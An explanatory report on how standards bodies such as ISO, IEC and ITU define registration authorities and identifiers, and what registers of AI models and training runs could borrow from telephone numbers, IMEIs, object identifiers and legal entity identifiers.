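# Standards-body registries and identifiers for AI models and training runs

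## What it means to register an AI model or a training run

A register of AI models is a list that gives each model a unique identifier and records some facts about it, so that people in different organisations can tell whether they are talking about the same model. A register of training runs does the same for the computations that produce models. International standards bodies have had written rules for registers since at least 1992, though they wrote them for things like character sets and network protocols. The question of whether to register models now arises for frontier models, the most capable of their time, because so many organisations have to make decisions about them.

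Suppose that three of those organisations each hold a report on a model that its developer sells as Model 4. A regulator has the safety filing that the developer submitted before release. A testing institute has results from a copy that it received two months earlier under a code name. A hospital group has an incident log showing that the system gave wrong drug doses one day in June. The log records the product name and a version label, which the developer moves to a new model whenever it ships an update. No one can tell from these three documents whether the institute tested the model that failed at the hospital, because "Model 4" is a trade name that the developer can give to any model. If the institute did test that model, someone should ask why the tests missed the fault. If it did not, an update may have introduced the fault, and the test results are irrelevant.

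### How a model comes out of a training run

The confusion comes from how developers make models. A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of a fixed pattern of arithmetic and a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine the output for any input. Large language models have billions of weights, and the biggest have more than a trillion. Before training, the weights are random and the output is noise. Training adjusts the weights in small steps. In each step, the software feeds the network a batch of text, has it predict each next token (a word or a piece of one), measures how wrong the predictions were, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. A large training run repeats this step a great many times, on thousands of chips, for weeks or months.

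Chips fail during long training runs, so engineers save the weights at intervals. Each saved copy, called a checkpoint, is a complete, working model that differs slightly from the one before it. A single run can leave hundreds of checkpoints.

Pretraining is the first stage and has usually been the largest. Developers train the model on an enormous amount of text, and often images, after which it can continue a document but makes a poor assistant. They then train it further on examples of good answers, on people's ratings of its answers, or on problems where a program can check the result. They repeat this stage many times, often after release, and may also compress the weights so that the model costs less to run. The three reports on Model 4 could therefore concern three sets of weights that are nearly alike but differ in the one respect that mattered at the hospital. Or they could concern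 the same weights, and so the same model, in a product changed only by a new filter in front of it.

A training run is a computation that sets or changes a model's weights. This definition is hard to apply because developers stop, restart and branch their runs, and people disagree about where one run or model ends and the next begins.

Laws that single out frontier models usually go by training compute, which they count in FLOP, floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers of the kind that computers use for fractions. For language models engineers commonly estimate the total like this:

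training compute ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of training tokens)

Two of the six operations are used to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. Training a model with a trillion weights on 17 trillion tokens of text therefore takes 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³, or just over 10²⁶ FLOP. The United States executive order on AI of October 2023 set its threshold for reporting a model at 10²⁶ FLOP, as described in a review of AI regulation by the research group Convergence Analysis (2024). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The order also had a threshold for computing clusters of 10²⁰ FLOP per second, which is a speed rather than a total. A cluster running at that speed without interruption would do 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or a little under twelve days. Anyone who has a model's weights can count them, but the file doesn't show how many tokens the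 model was trained on, so training compute is a fact about the run that can't be worked out from the file alone.

The same order asked companies to report training they had planned or begun, who possessed the resulting weights, and how the model did in red-team tests, in which people try to make it misbehave. It thus covered both the run, which is an event, and the model, which is a set of files. The run has a place and a starting date, and a regulator can hear of it before any finished model exists. People can copy, alter or steal the model's files long after the run is over.

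### A name, a record, a permission and a finding

People who call for the "registration" of AI often want more than a list, and much of the argument about it is confused because the word covers four things. An identifier is a name that picks out one object. A register is a record of these names and what they stand for. A licence is permission to do something. A certificate is a statement that somebody checked an object against a requirement and that it passed.

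Registration can be separate from permission and endorsement, as it is for printed journals. Most carry an ISSN, an eight-digit identifier defined by a standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO's *Maintenance agencies* lists the ISSN International Centre as the registration authority for ISSNs, and the Centre keeps a register of titles. Neither the identifier nor the register gives anyone permission to publish, and an ISSN does not guarantee the quality of a journal's contents. A journal that prints anything for a fee can have a valid one.

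Drug regulation combines registration with licensing and testing. Convergence Analysis cites drug regulation in the United States and the European Union as a precedent for AI model registries, and includes clinical trials before sale and methods for recalling a drug among the requirements of drug registries. But a list of drugs does not itself impose any requirements. The law forbids a company to sell a new drug until an agency has licensed it, the agency bases its decision on trial results, and the drug is listed only at the end of this process. The precedent therefore supports licensing and testing AI models as we license and test drugs, for which there may well be a good case, but it shows rather little about what a register would do alone.

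With an identifier on each report, the regulator, the institute and the hospital could tell whether they mean the same model. They could look up who is responsible for it in a register. They would still need another way to find out whether the model was safe and whether the developer had any right to sell it to hospitals.

### The bodies that write the rules

ISO publishes standards on a wide range of subjects, including paper sizes and country codes. It is not part of any government. Its members are national standards bodies, one per country, some of which are government agencies and others private associations. Committees of experts write the drafts, the national bodies vote on them, and members' dues pay for most of the Geneva office (ISO/IEC, 2026).

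The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) does similar work for electrical and electronic technology. It also has one member per country, called a National Committee. Close to 20,000 experts from industry, government, laboratories, universities and consumer groups take part, according to the IEC's 2018 web page *International Standards and Conformity Assessment for all electrical, electronic and related technologies*.

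ISO and IEC both cover computing, and they share a committee for it, JTC 1. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *JTC 1 Business Plan 2025* (2025) describes the committee as the place where ISO and IEC develop information technology standards that apply across domains. The American standards institute, ANSI, acts as its secretariat, and ANSI's *ISO/IEC JTC 1 Information Technology* lists 22 subcommittees, 35 participating national bodies and another 65 countries as observers. One of the subcommittees, SC 42, works on artificial intelligence. Each participating country has one vote, even if its ISO and IEC members are separate organisations.

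ITU-T is the standardization sector of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. Governments join ITU directly, as its 194 member states, alongside more than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations. ITU-T works through study groups and calls its standards Recommendations, some of which are joint texts with ISO and IEC. The most relevant here is X.660, which covers how registration authorities operate and is also an ISO/IEC standard with identical wording.

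None of these organisations can force anyone to use a standard. ITU-T describes its Recommendations as non-binding until a country adopts them in its own law, but says operators generally follow them because they are good and let networks connect to one another. The treaty on international telecommunications, as published by ITU, provides that a reference to a Recommendation does not give it the treaty's legal status. A standard becomes binding when a law or contract requires it, or in effect when a network leaves people no choice, as when a telephone with a number outside the numbering plan cannot receive calls. An AI model's weights run just as well without a registered number, so pressure to register would have to come from law or contract, unless the large cloud companies decided to refuse unregistered models.

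### What the standards bodies mean by registration

The newest definitions are in ITU-T's *Appointment and operations of registration authorities* (2026), a draft Recommendation numbered A.19. It may still change, since ITU's *TSB Circular 131* (2026) proposes it for approval at a meeting planned for February 2027. Several of A.19's terms come from X.660 or stay close to it. ITU-T's *Procedures for the operation of OSI Registration Authorities* (2004), an earlier edition of X.660, explains them more fully. The current edition dates from 2011.

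An object, or "object of interest", is anything that one can name and may register, generally in telecommunications or information processing. AI models and training runs both qualify, but so does almost anything else, so committees define classes to determine what may go on a register. The older rules of ISO/IEC JTC 1, since replaced, give the example of "fonts" as a class, with Times and Gothic as objects in it. A committee for AI would have to define the class "AI model" tightly enough for two clerks to agree on whether a new checkpoint needs a new number.

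An identifier is a series of digits, characters and symbols, or any other form of data, that identifies something. This covers both a number from an official list and a string that software computes from a file. A register is the set of files that holds the assigned identifiers and the information associated with each object. The draft requires only the identifier, the first applicant and the current owner with their addresses, a contact person, some dates and, if the particular standard requires it, a technical definition of the object. A committee can add more fields.

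The draft defines registration as assigning a unique identifier to an object "in a way that makes the assignment available to interested parties". The developer's code name for the copy it sent to the institute does not meet this definition, because the hospital cannot look it up. "Model 4" does not meet it either, because it covers several objects. The assignment can be available without being public, and the draft lets a standard keep parts of the information confidential.

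To keep identifiers unique, a registration authority must never give the same one to two objects that are on the register at the same time. It is harder to guarantee that each object has only one identifier. Two companies could submit the same model under different names, and the model would get two identifiers unless the authority spotted the duplicate. Two current reports with the same identifier would therefore concern the same object, but two reports with different identifiers might as well. The draft tells committees to think about how to match entries because of such duplicates.

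An applicant, which can be a person or an organisation, asks a registration authority for an identifier, and an object is not listed unless someone applies. Under the draft, the registration authority is an organisation with legal personality that ITU-T appoints to assign the identifiers and maintain the register. ISO and IEC appoint theirs under parallel rules. The 2004 edition of X.660 was broader and allowed for "an organization, a standard or an automated facility", so a computer program or a list printed in a standard could count as a registration authority.

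The 2004 text also gives the authority two roles. The administrative role is to assign names and make them available. The technical role is to record the definitions of the objects and verify that each definition takes the form the relevant standard requires. This verification is the closest registration comes to certification, but the two are still quite different. A certificate attests conformity, which the older JTC 1 rules define as "fulfilment by a product, process or service of specified requirements", whereas the registration authority checks only that an entry describes a model in the required form, not that the model behaves properly.

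### The other kind of model registry

Convergence Analysis warns that engineers already use the phrase "model registry" to mean something else, typically a private database of trained models that a developer uses for version control and to compare training runs. It may hold checkpoints along with the data and settings behind them. Its labels need only be unique within the company, and outsiders cannot see the database.

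In AI governance, a model registry is a central database that governments use to track AI models, usually deployed ones. Convergence Analysis notes that developers typically have to submit a model before release, with basic information such as its purpose, computational size and features of the underlying algorithm, and in some cases test results or a safety assessment. The developer's engineers keep much more detailed records. With a decent private registry, a developer could probably say within the hour which weights a testing institute had evaluated and which ones a hospital was using, but the regulator would have to take the developer's word for it. A shared identifier could give the regulator a fixed reference that the developer cannot change unnoticed, while the detailed history stays in the company's own files.

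People disagree about where such an identifier should come from. Some want a standards body to define what counts as a model or a run and appoint a registration authority to number them. Others want governments to run the registers and require developers by law to register. Still others want no central list and would have software compute the identifier from the model's files or attach one to each running system.

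## How ISO, IEC and ITU decide what can be registered and who registers it

Before anyone can apply for an identifier, a standards committee has to decide what kind of thing needs registering, define it, and find an organisation willing to register it. ISO, IEC and ITU have rules for each step. The rules differ mostly on who controls the registration authority once it exists. Much of ITU's draft repeats the older rules of JTC 1, the joint ISO and IEC committee, sometimes word for word.

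### Classes, objects and levels

The older JTC 1 rules set out some of the basic choices more fully than their successors do. Under those rules, committees defined each class, such as fonts, in a standard, and individual fonts got their names later, one application at a time. National bodies have to vote on every standard, and even under the latest rules, summarised in ISO (2026), a project has 36 months to reach approval, so a committee could not keep up with new fonts if it voted on each one. The committee votes once, on what counts as a font and what an applicant must supply, and someone else assigns the names.

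A register can be flat or hierarchical. In a flat register, every name comes from a single list, as with the character sets that a JTC 1 authority recorded under ISO 2375. In a hierarchical register, the top-level body divides the available names among lower bodies, which can divide their shares further. JTC 1's example was ISO 6523, a standard for identifying organisations.

A hierarchy keeps identifiers unique without anyone having to see the whole list. If the top body gives the prefix 17 to one organisation and 18 to another, both can assign the number 5 and the full identifiers, 17.5 and 18.5, will still differ. Each organisation only has to avoid reusing its own numbers. However, both can number the same object without noticing, and the top body may hold no record of individual objects. A flat register is more likely to catch the duplicate, but one authority has to handle every application.

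JTC 1 required two standards for every type of registration that needed its own authority. A technical standard defined the objects, and a procedure standard set the authority's rules, including who could apply, how long each step could take, when to refuse an application and how an applicant could appeal. The same group wrote both, but it had to consult a second JTC 1 group that specialised in registration authorities. Any committee that thought its standard needed registration also had to get the second group's agreement.

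The committee could limit who applied. If it accepted only national standards bodies, for instance, a company would have had to persuade its national body to apply. The contents of the register were public unless the committee had a reason to withhold them. JTC 1 thought publication generally served users best, and a committee that wanted to keep some data confidential had to specify which.

JTC 1 let each committee decide whether a registration authority would have a technical role, which meant checking an object's definition. An authority without this role checked only that the applicant was eligible, had paid and had filled in the form properly, and then assigned a name. An authority with it also compared the definition with the technical standard, told the applicant the result, and refused an object that did not conform. For a character set, this might mean checking that the applicant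 had listed every character with its code in the prescribed layout. The choice affects how useful a register is, because without the technical role nobody has checked that its definitions are usable.

### Appointing a monopoly

The current rules for ISO and IEC are in Annex H of the *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1*, the manual their committees follow. ISO told its members that the 21st edition would take effect on 5 October 2026 and replace the separate ISO, IEC and JTC 1 supplements with a single text.

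Under Annex H, ISO and IEC appoint a single registration authority for each standard that needs one, and they call the result "a de facto monopoly situation". An applicant who dislikes the fees or the service cannot register elsewhere. Most of the annex's rules make sense as ways to control a body with that monopoly.

The committee first passes a resolution that its standard needs a registration authority, and informs the office of the chief executive. The office will stop publication of any standard that has skipped this procedure, so the committee has good reason to do this early. The committee then writes the standard, which must describe the identifiers, or the method for generating them, along with the services the authority will provide.

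The standard must leave out the authority's name, contract terms and the detailed procedures for providing the service. ISO publishes the name on a web page instead, so that a change of authority does not force a revision of the standard. The authority can put the procedures in its own handbook. Previously, a JTC 1 authority had to follow steps and deadlines that national bodies had voted on, whereas an authority under Annex H seems to have a good deal of freedom to write them.

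The committee issues a public call for candidates and publishes the weight of each criterion. A candidate must prove that it is a legal entity, state that it is willing to take the role, and document its experience in the field. It must also show that it can provide the service internationally, with evidence such as a financial plan, a staff list, a description of its premises, and proof that it could pay if held liable for a mistake. If it intends to delegate work to "registration agencies", which may be national or regional, it must declare this, and it remains responsible for what they do.

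The committee recommends a candidate, and the technical management board, which supervises the committees, appoints the authority by ballot. If there is no suitable organisation, the board can give the job to the chief executive's office. An authority that wants to charge fees needs a second vote, by the governing board of ISO or IEC. It may charge only enough to recover its costs and should not profit from its monopoly. ISO, IEC and their members contribute nothing, so the authority must rely on applicants' fees or its own money.

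Each registration authority then signs a contract based on a common template. ISO and IEC will not publish a new standard until the authority has signed. The management board can make an exception for a revised standard that the market badly needs while the two sides are still negotiating.

The committee oversees the authority once it starts work. The authority sends the committee an annual report, which the committee is explicitly required to read. In the first part, the authority confirms that it is providing the service, that its agencies are complying with the contract and that users are getting what they need. In the second, it lists complaints about its fees, access to the data and the data's accuracy, and explains what it has done about them. The committee compares this with what it hears from industry and reports to the chief executive's office at least once a year. If something is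 wrong, the remedies range from advice and a revision of the standard to audits and, in severe cases, ending the contract.

The committee must not hear appeals in disputes between users and the registration authority, because ISO/IEC do not want to appear responsible for the registration service. It may pass on a complaint and help the authority deal with it. Users must therefore take complaints to the organisation that caused them, which is contractually obliged to deal with them.

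The contract can end because it expires, both sides agree to end it, one side terminates it for cause, the authority goes bankrupt, or ISO or IEC withdraws the standard. During the notice period, the committee has to make sure the service continues. It then normally issues a new public call, but it may skip this if it has a qualified successor in mind and a new search would disrupt the service too much.

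### ITU's draft, from the first decision to the last appeal

ITU has no comparable rules in force. The need for them became apparent in two joint projects between ITU-T study groups (its technical committees) and subcommittees of JTC 1. According to a working draft (ITU, 2024), the partners had no procedure for agreeing on one authority for a shared standard, and the outcome did not satisfy the ITU side. In 2012, a group that had studied the problem recommended that ITU-T write guidelines. The first draft, from the same year, drew on a JTC 1 document that is no longer in force.

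The project then seems to have been inactive for about a decade, because ITU-T's work programme first lists it in January 2023. A year later ITU-T's advisory group, TSAG, changed the planned text from a supplement, which gives guidance, to a full Recommendation. TSAG determined the text, now numbered A.19, on 30 January 2026. Determination allows governments to consider a draft but does not make it a standard. ITU's *LS/o on Information on determined Recommendation A.RA* (2026) announced the step to five study groups. ITU has asked its member states to say by 20 January 2027 whether the draft may go forward, and any that object should give reasons and suggest changes. Approval would come at the meeting planned for 1–5 February 2027. The work programme entry, last updated in April 2026, lists nothing after the determination.

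The draft in ITU (2026) opens with a rule that study groups should "make every attempt to avoid the necessity for registration" and, where they can't, use an existing scheme, such as the ISO country codes, before creating another. JTC 1 had the same rule in nearly the same words. Neither text gives a reason, but there are obvious ones. A scheme costs money for as long as anyone relies on its identifiers, and a second scheme for the same objects brings back the confusion that the first one removed. The draft does not apply if ITU-T's secretariat (TSB) does the registering or if a Recommendation prints the full list of identifiers.

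A study group that still needs an authority informs TSB early. It should also show its plans to Study Group 2, which leads ITU-T's work on numbering and identification. It then writes a governing text that combines what JTC 1 had split between two standards. The text must define the class of objects, state who may apply and describe how the authority validates a definition. It must also give the time limit for each step, the grounds for refusal, the appeal procedure and, where relevant, the data that stay confidential. It must leave out the authority's name and the contract terms, as a standard under Annex H must, and it must also leave out the fees. But the detailed procedure stays in the governing text, which ITU's members approve, and the authority cannot rewrite it in a handbook.

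The study group must also design the identifiers, including their length, characters and any reserved ranges, and decide how the authority will recognise duplicates. It should leave room for growth where possible. It must also state whether an authority can ever reuse an identifier that its holder has given up or the authority has reclaimed. Reuse helps when short numbers are running out, but it makes old documents ambiguous. If number 412 passes from one font to another in 2030, someone who finds it in an undated report cannot tell which font the report means.

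Most of the compulsory fields in the register describe the holder of the identifier. The only field about the object is its technical definition, which is included only if the governing text requires it. The authority has to keep backups, protect confidential data, and let applicants see and update their own information.

Under the draft, an authority can reject an application for five reasons:

- the applicant does not meet the criteria;
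- the fee is missing;
- the information is incomplete or incomprehensible;
- the justification for an entry is inadequate;
- the object does not conform to the governing text.

A clerk could settle most of these by comparing the form with the rules. Deciding whether a justification is adequate is harder, because it can mean judging whether an object should get a number at all. The study group has to define what counts as adequate, and a loose definition would give the authority a fair amount of discretion over what it registers.

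To appoint the authority, the study group publishes an open call for offers in ITU's Operational Bulletin at least three months before the meeting that will choose among the candidates. It also publishes the responses. Candidates must meet six criteria that closely follow those of Annex H, and the study group confirms each one's legal status with the government of the country where it is based. According to a note, study groups may have trouble finding anyone willing to take on the work. This is probably because the authority can only recover its costs, even though it has a monopoly. If no one is willing, study groups may approach particular organisations, as long as they do so openly.

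The authority may charge applicants if the study group agrees, again to recover costs, and ITU pays nothing towards the service. The authority submits an annual activity report, which the study group publishes, and the authority can be replaced if it fails to submit one.

If an applicant disputes a decision, the authority should first try to settle it informally. If that fails, the applicant can appeal formally, and the study group takes part in the appeal. The ITU and ISO/IEC rules take opposite approaches to the parent committee's role. If an authority served a joint standard, which is the case that led ITU to start drafting, the ITU study group would have to take part in appeals, while the ISO/IEC committee would have to avoid becoming the appeal body.

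A study group can replace an authority that no longer meets the criteria by issuing a new call. If the authority itself decides to stop, the study group should ensure that the service continues in the meantime and that the register passes to the successor. The draft has no matching provision for an authority that the study group has dismissed. It also doesn't require a contract with the authority, although the editors had considered one. Unless the parties signed a contract anyway, a dismissed authority seems to have no reason other than goodwill to hand over its files.

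### What ITU's members argued about

In the margins of ITU's July 2024 draft, Study Group 2 objected that every registration authority should be an ITU member, since the authority would be using ITU resources. The United Kingdom wanted at least associate membership. Study Group 2 also wanted applicants to be members, arguing that membership was necessary to make them comply with Recommendations. The editors suspected that it had confused applicants with authorities, because an applicant is any user of the scheme and need not belong to ITU. Study Group 2 replied that it had not confused them and that both should be members.

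Under the text that TSAG determined, each study group should consider whether to require applicants to be members. If a study group did require this, an object made by a non-member could be registered only if a member could apply on the non-member's behalf.

Study Group 2 also disputed who should choose the authority. It thought the Director of TSB should decide, on the advice of some authoritative group, and warned that leaving the decision to a study group could raise problems of personal liability. A marked-up draft (ITU, 2026) partly addresses this objection by replacing the study group's "approval" of the chosen candidate with "consideration" and sending the name to the Director as advice. The study group still runs the call and evaluates the candidates, so its preference will probably determine the choice in practice.

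The marked copy also redefines a registration authority, which was an organisation "entitled and trusted" to do the work and is now one "appointed" to do it. The new wording is more accurate, because a candidate has to supply its statutes, experience and financial plans, and a study group could not judge from these whether users trust it.

The United Kingdom argued that fees were a commercial matter in which ITU should have no involvement, and Study Group 2 agreed that they were outside ITU's remit. The clause limiting fees to costs remained anyway. It gives applicants some protection, which they would lose if ITU did not regulate fees at all.

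The most serious gap that Study Group 2 found was in oversight. It pointed out that the draft contained nothing about data protection and gave TSB no way to audit a register to check that the authority was following the governing text or A.19 itself. In April 2024 the group in charge of the draft noted that it could add a power of audit to the oversight clause, but the determined text has none. A study group stays in contact with the authority and reads its annual report, but the authority writes that report about itself. By contrast, ISO/IEC include audits among their corrective measures.

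Study Group 11 pointed out that an authority sometimes needs to verify an applicant's submission before making an entry. It proposed 22 definitions from guidelines of the CA/Browser Forum, an industry group whose members issue certificates that confirm which company is behind a website. They included terms for official business records, registered offices and letters from accountants. The editors found at least one of these too detailed and doubted whether others applied.

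The issue came back in January 2026, when China Mobile, China Telecom and the Chinese research institute CAICT made a shorter proposal. According to an editor's draft for that month's meeting (ITU, 2026), it would have required applicants to prove their legal personality, for instance with a certified copy of a business licence, and to show "a clear and legitimate relationship to the object", such as being its owner, developer or operator. The text that TSAG determined at the end of the meeting contains neither requirement. Each study group can still choose whether to set such criteria for its own register.

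### What a registration authority checks

Neither Annex H nor the general text of A.19 obliges the authority to ask who made a font, so an entry can pass all the other checks and still be false. Suppose a company applies to register a font that another company designed. The authority confirms that the applicant is eligible and has paid, and that the form is complete. If it has a technical role, it also compares the definition with the standard. It searches the register for duplicates, finds none because the real designer has never applied, and assigns an unused number. The authority has followed every rule, but the register now names the wrong company as the owner.

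The conformity check is also limited. The authority compares a definition with the standard that governs it, and how much it can verify this way depends on the class of object. A character set is a list of characters and their codes, so an authority that has the full definition can check all of it. With a piece of equipment, if the standard asks for the weight and the applicant enters nine kilograms, the authority can see that the number is plausible and in the right units. Someone would have to weigh the equipment to confirm it, and these rules give the authority no general right to demand a sample. A committee could require samples or files as part of the application, but it would then need to find an authority with the staff to examine them for fees that only cover costs.

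The registration authority also does not assess the quality of the objects it registers. ISO/IEC JTC 1 covered product testing in a separate policy, which required committees to write verifiable requirements and aimed to have a supplier's own declaration recognised as a legitimate statement of conformity.

Entries can also go out of date. A.19 provides for a periodic review of successful applicants, but it lets each study group decide what the review covers and has no general rule for reinspecting the registered objects. If a designer redraws half the letters of a registered font, the entry will describe the old version until the owner updates it. These rules don't provide for fines, but the authority can refuse an application or, if the governing text permits, withdraw an identifier.

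Authorities would therefore learn of most false entries only when somebody noticed and complained. Annex H allows for this by requiring authorities to report each year any complaints about the accuracy of their data. Relying on complaints works best where the register is public and its readers know the objects well, as rival font designers presumably would. If a committee keeps part of a register confidential, fewer people can spot mistakes in that part.

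## How telephone, device and company identifiers work, and what makes people use them

A registration authority that never sees the objects on its register relies on other people to notice missing or false entries, and whether they notice depends on how they use the identifier. Someone who dials a wrong number usually finds out within seconds, but a wrong number on a form can stay there for decades if nobody checks it. Telephone numbers, mobile device numbers, object identifiers and company identifiers have all been in use long enough to show how much this matters.

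### Telephone numbers

ISO gives the telephone number of its secretariat in Geneva as +41 22 749 01 11. The plus sign stands for whatever prefix the caller's country uses for international calls, 41 is the country code for Switzerland, 22 covers the Geneva area, and the remaining digits identify a line. The number belongs to the line or subscription rather than to a handset or a person, so a customer who buys a new phone keeps the old number.

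ITU-T's Recommendation E.164 sets the structure of international telephone numbers and limits them to 15 digits. The current edition, ITU's *The international public telecommunication numbering plan* (2026), defines eight categories of number. Most people dial only the geographic ones. Others cover satellite services, networks, groups of countries, trials, and connected machines such as electricity meters.

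Under a companion Recommendation, E.164.1 (*Criteria and procedures for the reservation, assignment and reclamation of E.164 country codes*), the Director of TSB, ITU-T's secretariat, assigns country codes and can take them back, working with the responsible study group. The holder of a code normally decides how to use the digits after it. For geographic codes, this means each member state manages its own numbers, according to ITU's guidance on national numbering (2021). A national regulator typically gives blocks of numbers to telephone companies, which give single numbers to customers. ITU therefore has no list of the world's telephone lines and doesn't need one. Universal international freephone numbers are an exception. Because they work in several countries and belong to none of them, a central administrator manages the digits after the code.

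When someone in Canada dials ISO's Swiss number, the Canadian network reads the digits from the left until it recognises the country code, 41, then hands the call to a carrier with a route to Switzerland. It doesn't have to interpret the rest. The Swiss network uses the remaining digits to find the company that serves the line. Where customers can keep their numbers when they change companies, this means looking the number up in a database. That company then makes the telephone ring. The digits also help determine the price of the call. Each network along the way uses the number because it could not deliver or bill the call otherwise.

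Neither ITU nor the Canadian network verifies who owns the line. Many countries require customers to show an identity document when they buy a SIM card, but the call would go through without this check. The numbering plan is voluntary, like all ITU Recommendations, although CADE's *ITU updates global telephone numbering standard to reflect evolving services* notes that it is widely implemented.

The caller's number shown on the recipient's screen is much less reliable. It comes from the same numbering plan, but the network doesn't need it to connect the call, so a call with a false number still goes through. Fraudsters use this to pose as banks. Regulators have had to add a separate check, such as the digital signatures that American carriers must attach to calls on the internet-based parts of their networks.

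### Mobile device numbers

Mobile phones have an International Mobile Equipment Identity, or IMEI, which identifies the device regardless of the SIM card it contains. A phone that takes two SIM cards normally has two IMEIs, so even with mass-produced hardware, there isn't exactly one identifier per device.

The IMEI 490154203237518 begins with a type allocation code, 49015420, which identifies the brand, make and model. The next six digits, 323751, are the serial number of one unit, and the final 8 is a check digit. The GSM Association (GSMA), the trade association of mobile operators, is responsible for the type codes and has approved regional bodies to issue them. The manufacturer assigns the serial numbers and must keep them unique. Six digits allow for a million units, so a popular model needs more than one type code. The overriding principles in GSMA's *TS.06 v28.1 IMEI Allocation and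 Approval Process* (2025) are to preserve the range of available numbers, prevent duplication and maintain security.

This structure separates the type of phone from the individual unit. Someone who finds a fault in one phone model can use its type codes to identify phones of that model, and someone who loses a phone can have that one phone blocked. An identifier for AI could likewise distinguish a model from an instance, which is one running copy of a system.

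The check digit comes from the Luhn formula, which bank card numbers also use. The formula doubles every other digit of the first 14, starting with the rightmost, and adds together the digits of any two-digit result, so 18 becomes 9.

| Digit | 4 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After doubling | 4 | 18 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
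| After adding | 4 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

The bottom row adds up to 52. The check digit has to bring the total to a multiple of ten, so it must be 8.

If a clerk types 6 instead of 9 as the second digit, the doubled 6 becomes 12 and then 3, the total falls to 54, and the software rejects the number. The formula catches every error in a single digit and nearly every swap of two neighbouring digits. It misses a swap of 9 and 0, because each adds the same amount to the total whether or not it is doubled. Swapping the 9 and 0 at the start of this number gives 409154203237518, which also passes the test. A correct check digit is therefore good evidence, but not proof, that nobody mistyped the number.

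An IMEI's check digit helps catch mistakes when people read out or type the number, for instance to report a theft. The phone doesn't transmit this digit to the network, according to ITU's *Reliability of International Mobile station Equipment Identity (IMEI)* (2020). Passing the check is no evidence that the phone is genuine, because the formula is public and one in ten random strings of 15 digits will pass. A valid number copied from another phone will always pass.

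When the owner switches on a phone, the SIM card must authenticate itself to the network with a secret key. The phone also sends its IMEI, but the network normally can't check whether the manufacturer gave that number to that phone. An operator with an equipment identity register can look up the IMEI in a white, grey or black list and turn away a blacklisted phone. It can check again when the phone moves to another area or makes a call. These checks are optional, and a blacklisted phone may still work on a network whose operator doesn't share the list.

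An IMEI is also not evidence that a regulator has approved the phone. A European directive ended the link between regulatory approval and the assignment of numbers in April 2000, and the administrators now give numbers to legitimate manufacturers without asking for evidence of approval.

Estimates collected by ITU suggest that a tenth or more of the phones on a number of networks have had duplicated or blank IMEIs, even though IMEIs are meant to be unique. The estimates come from operators, regulators, a chip company and news reports, and they vary in quality. Counterfeit phones that never had a proper IMEI may account for part of the total.

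### Object identifiers

Object identifiers (OIDs) follow the scheme described in X.660, also numbered ISO/IEC 9834-1. An OID can name almost anything, including an algorithm, a file format, an organisation or a type of network equipment. Its numbers, separated by dots, trace a path down a tree.

The tree has three top branches. Branch 0 belongs to ITU-T, branch 1 to ISO, and branch 2 to both jointly. Whoever holds a node can create and number nodes below it without asking anyone, and can give them to others, who can do the same. As in any hierarchical register, holders only have to avoid reusing their own numbers.

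The identifier 1.2.840.113549.1.1.11 appears in a very large number of website certificates, the small files that let a browser check that it has reached the right site. Read from the left, it goes like this:

- 1 is ISO;
- 2 is the branch for ISO's national members;
- 840 is the United States;
- 113549 is RSA Data Security, an American company that sold encryption software;
- 1.1 is one of that company's specifications;
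- 11 is a particular method of signing data.

ISO had no part in choosing the numbers after 113549. Once the company had its node, it could number its specifications and methods without applying to anyone.

Different bodies manage different parts of the tree. ISO lists the Standards Council of Canada as the registration authority for international organisations that want a node under the joint branch, and the Korea Internet & Security Agency for applications that rely on identification tags. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority gives any organisation a free node under 1.3.6.1.4.1 and asks for little more than a name and contact details. The networking company Cisco has number 9 there and uses 1.3.6.1.4.1.9.1 for its products, with a further number for each model of router or switch.

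The authority for a branch may check who is applying for a node. Nobody outside the company has to check the OIDs it assigns below that node, and it can assign one to something it never describes in public. An AI developer could start numbering its models and checkpoints under its own node now. Outsiders could tell the numbers apart, but they would not know what each one stood for unless the developer told them.

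A wrong or unfamiliar OID has consequences when software has to act on it. A browser that receives a certificate looks up the OID of the signing method in its own code. If it doesn't recognise the number, it cannot check the signature and refuses the connection. If the OID names the wrong method, the check fails. A website owner who gets this wrong loses visitors, which is a strong reason to fix it. The consequences are smaller for Cisco's product numbers. Network management software requests a device's OID to identify it, and an unfamiliar number may only put "unknown device" on the administrator's screen.

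### Company identifiers

When the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, regulators and other banks struggled to work out who owed what to whom, partly because firms used different names and codes for Lehman's many subsidiaries. The response was the legal entity identifier (LEI), which ISO 17442 defines. An LEI identifies a legal entity such as a company, fund or public body. A subsidiary can have its own LEI if it is a separate legal entity.

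An LEI has 20 letters and digits. The first four identify the issuer that assigned it, the next 14 identify the entity and have no meaning in themselves, and the last two are check digits. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), which manages the system, has the LEI 506700GE1G29325QX363. The check replaces each letter with a number, from 10 for A to 35 for Z, and reads the result as a single number, 5067001614116293252633363. Dividing this by 97 must leave a remainder of 1, and it does. About one in 97 random strings would pass this test, far fewer than would pass the Luhn formula. Like the Luhn formula, though, it detects only mistakes in writing the number down.

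GLEIF is a non-profit foundation in Switzerland. The Financial Stability Board, a body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, set it up in 2014, and a committee of public authorities from many countries oversees it. GLEIF accredits the issuers. A company pays a fee to its issuer and can usually choose among several, unlike an applicant to a sole registration authority under the ISO and IEC rules.

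LEI issuers verify more than anyone does in the other three schemes. They must confirm that the entity exists and compare its reference data, such as its legal name and address, with an authoritative source, often the national business register. GLEIF's *Global LEI Data Quality Report* (2026) calls this corroboration. Issuers can do it cheaply because governments already keep company registers for other purposes. Issuers don't judge whether the company is honest or solvent.

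A company's LEI needs renewing every year because the company's details can change. If the company doesn't renew, its record changes from "issued" to "lapsed", according to the vendor LEI Worldwide. The number isn't reassigned, so old documents that mention it still identify the same company, but readers no longer know whether the address and other details are current.

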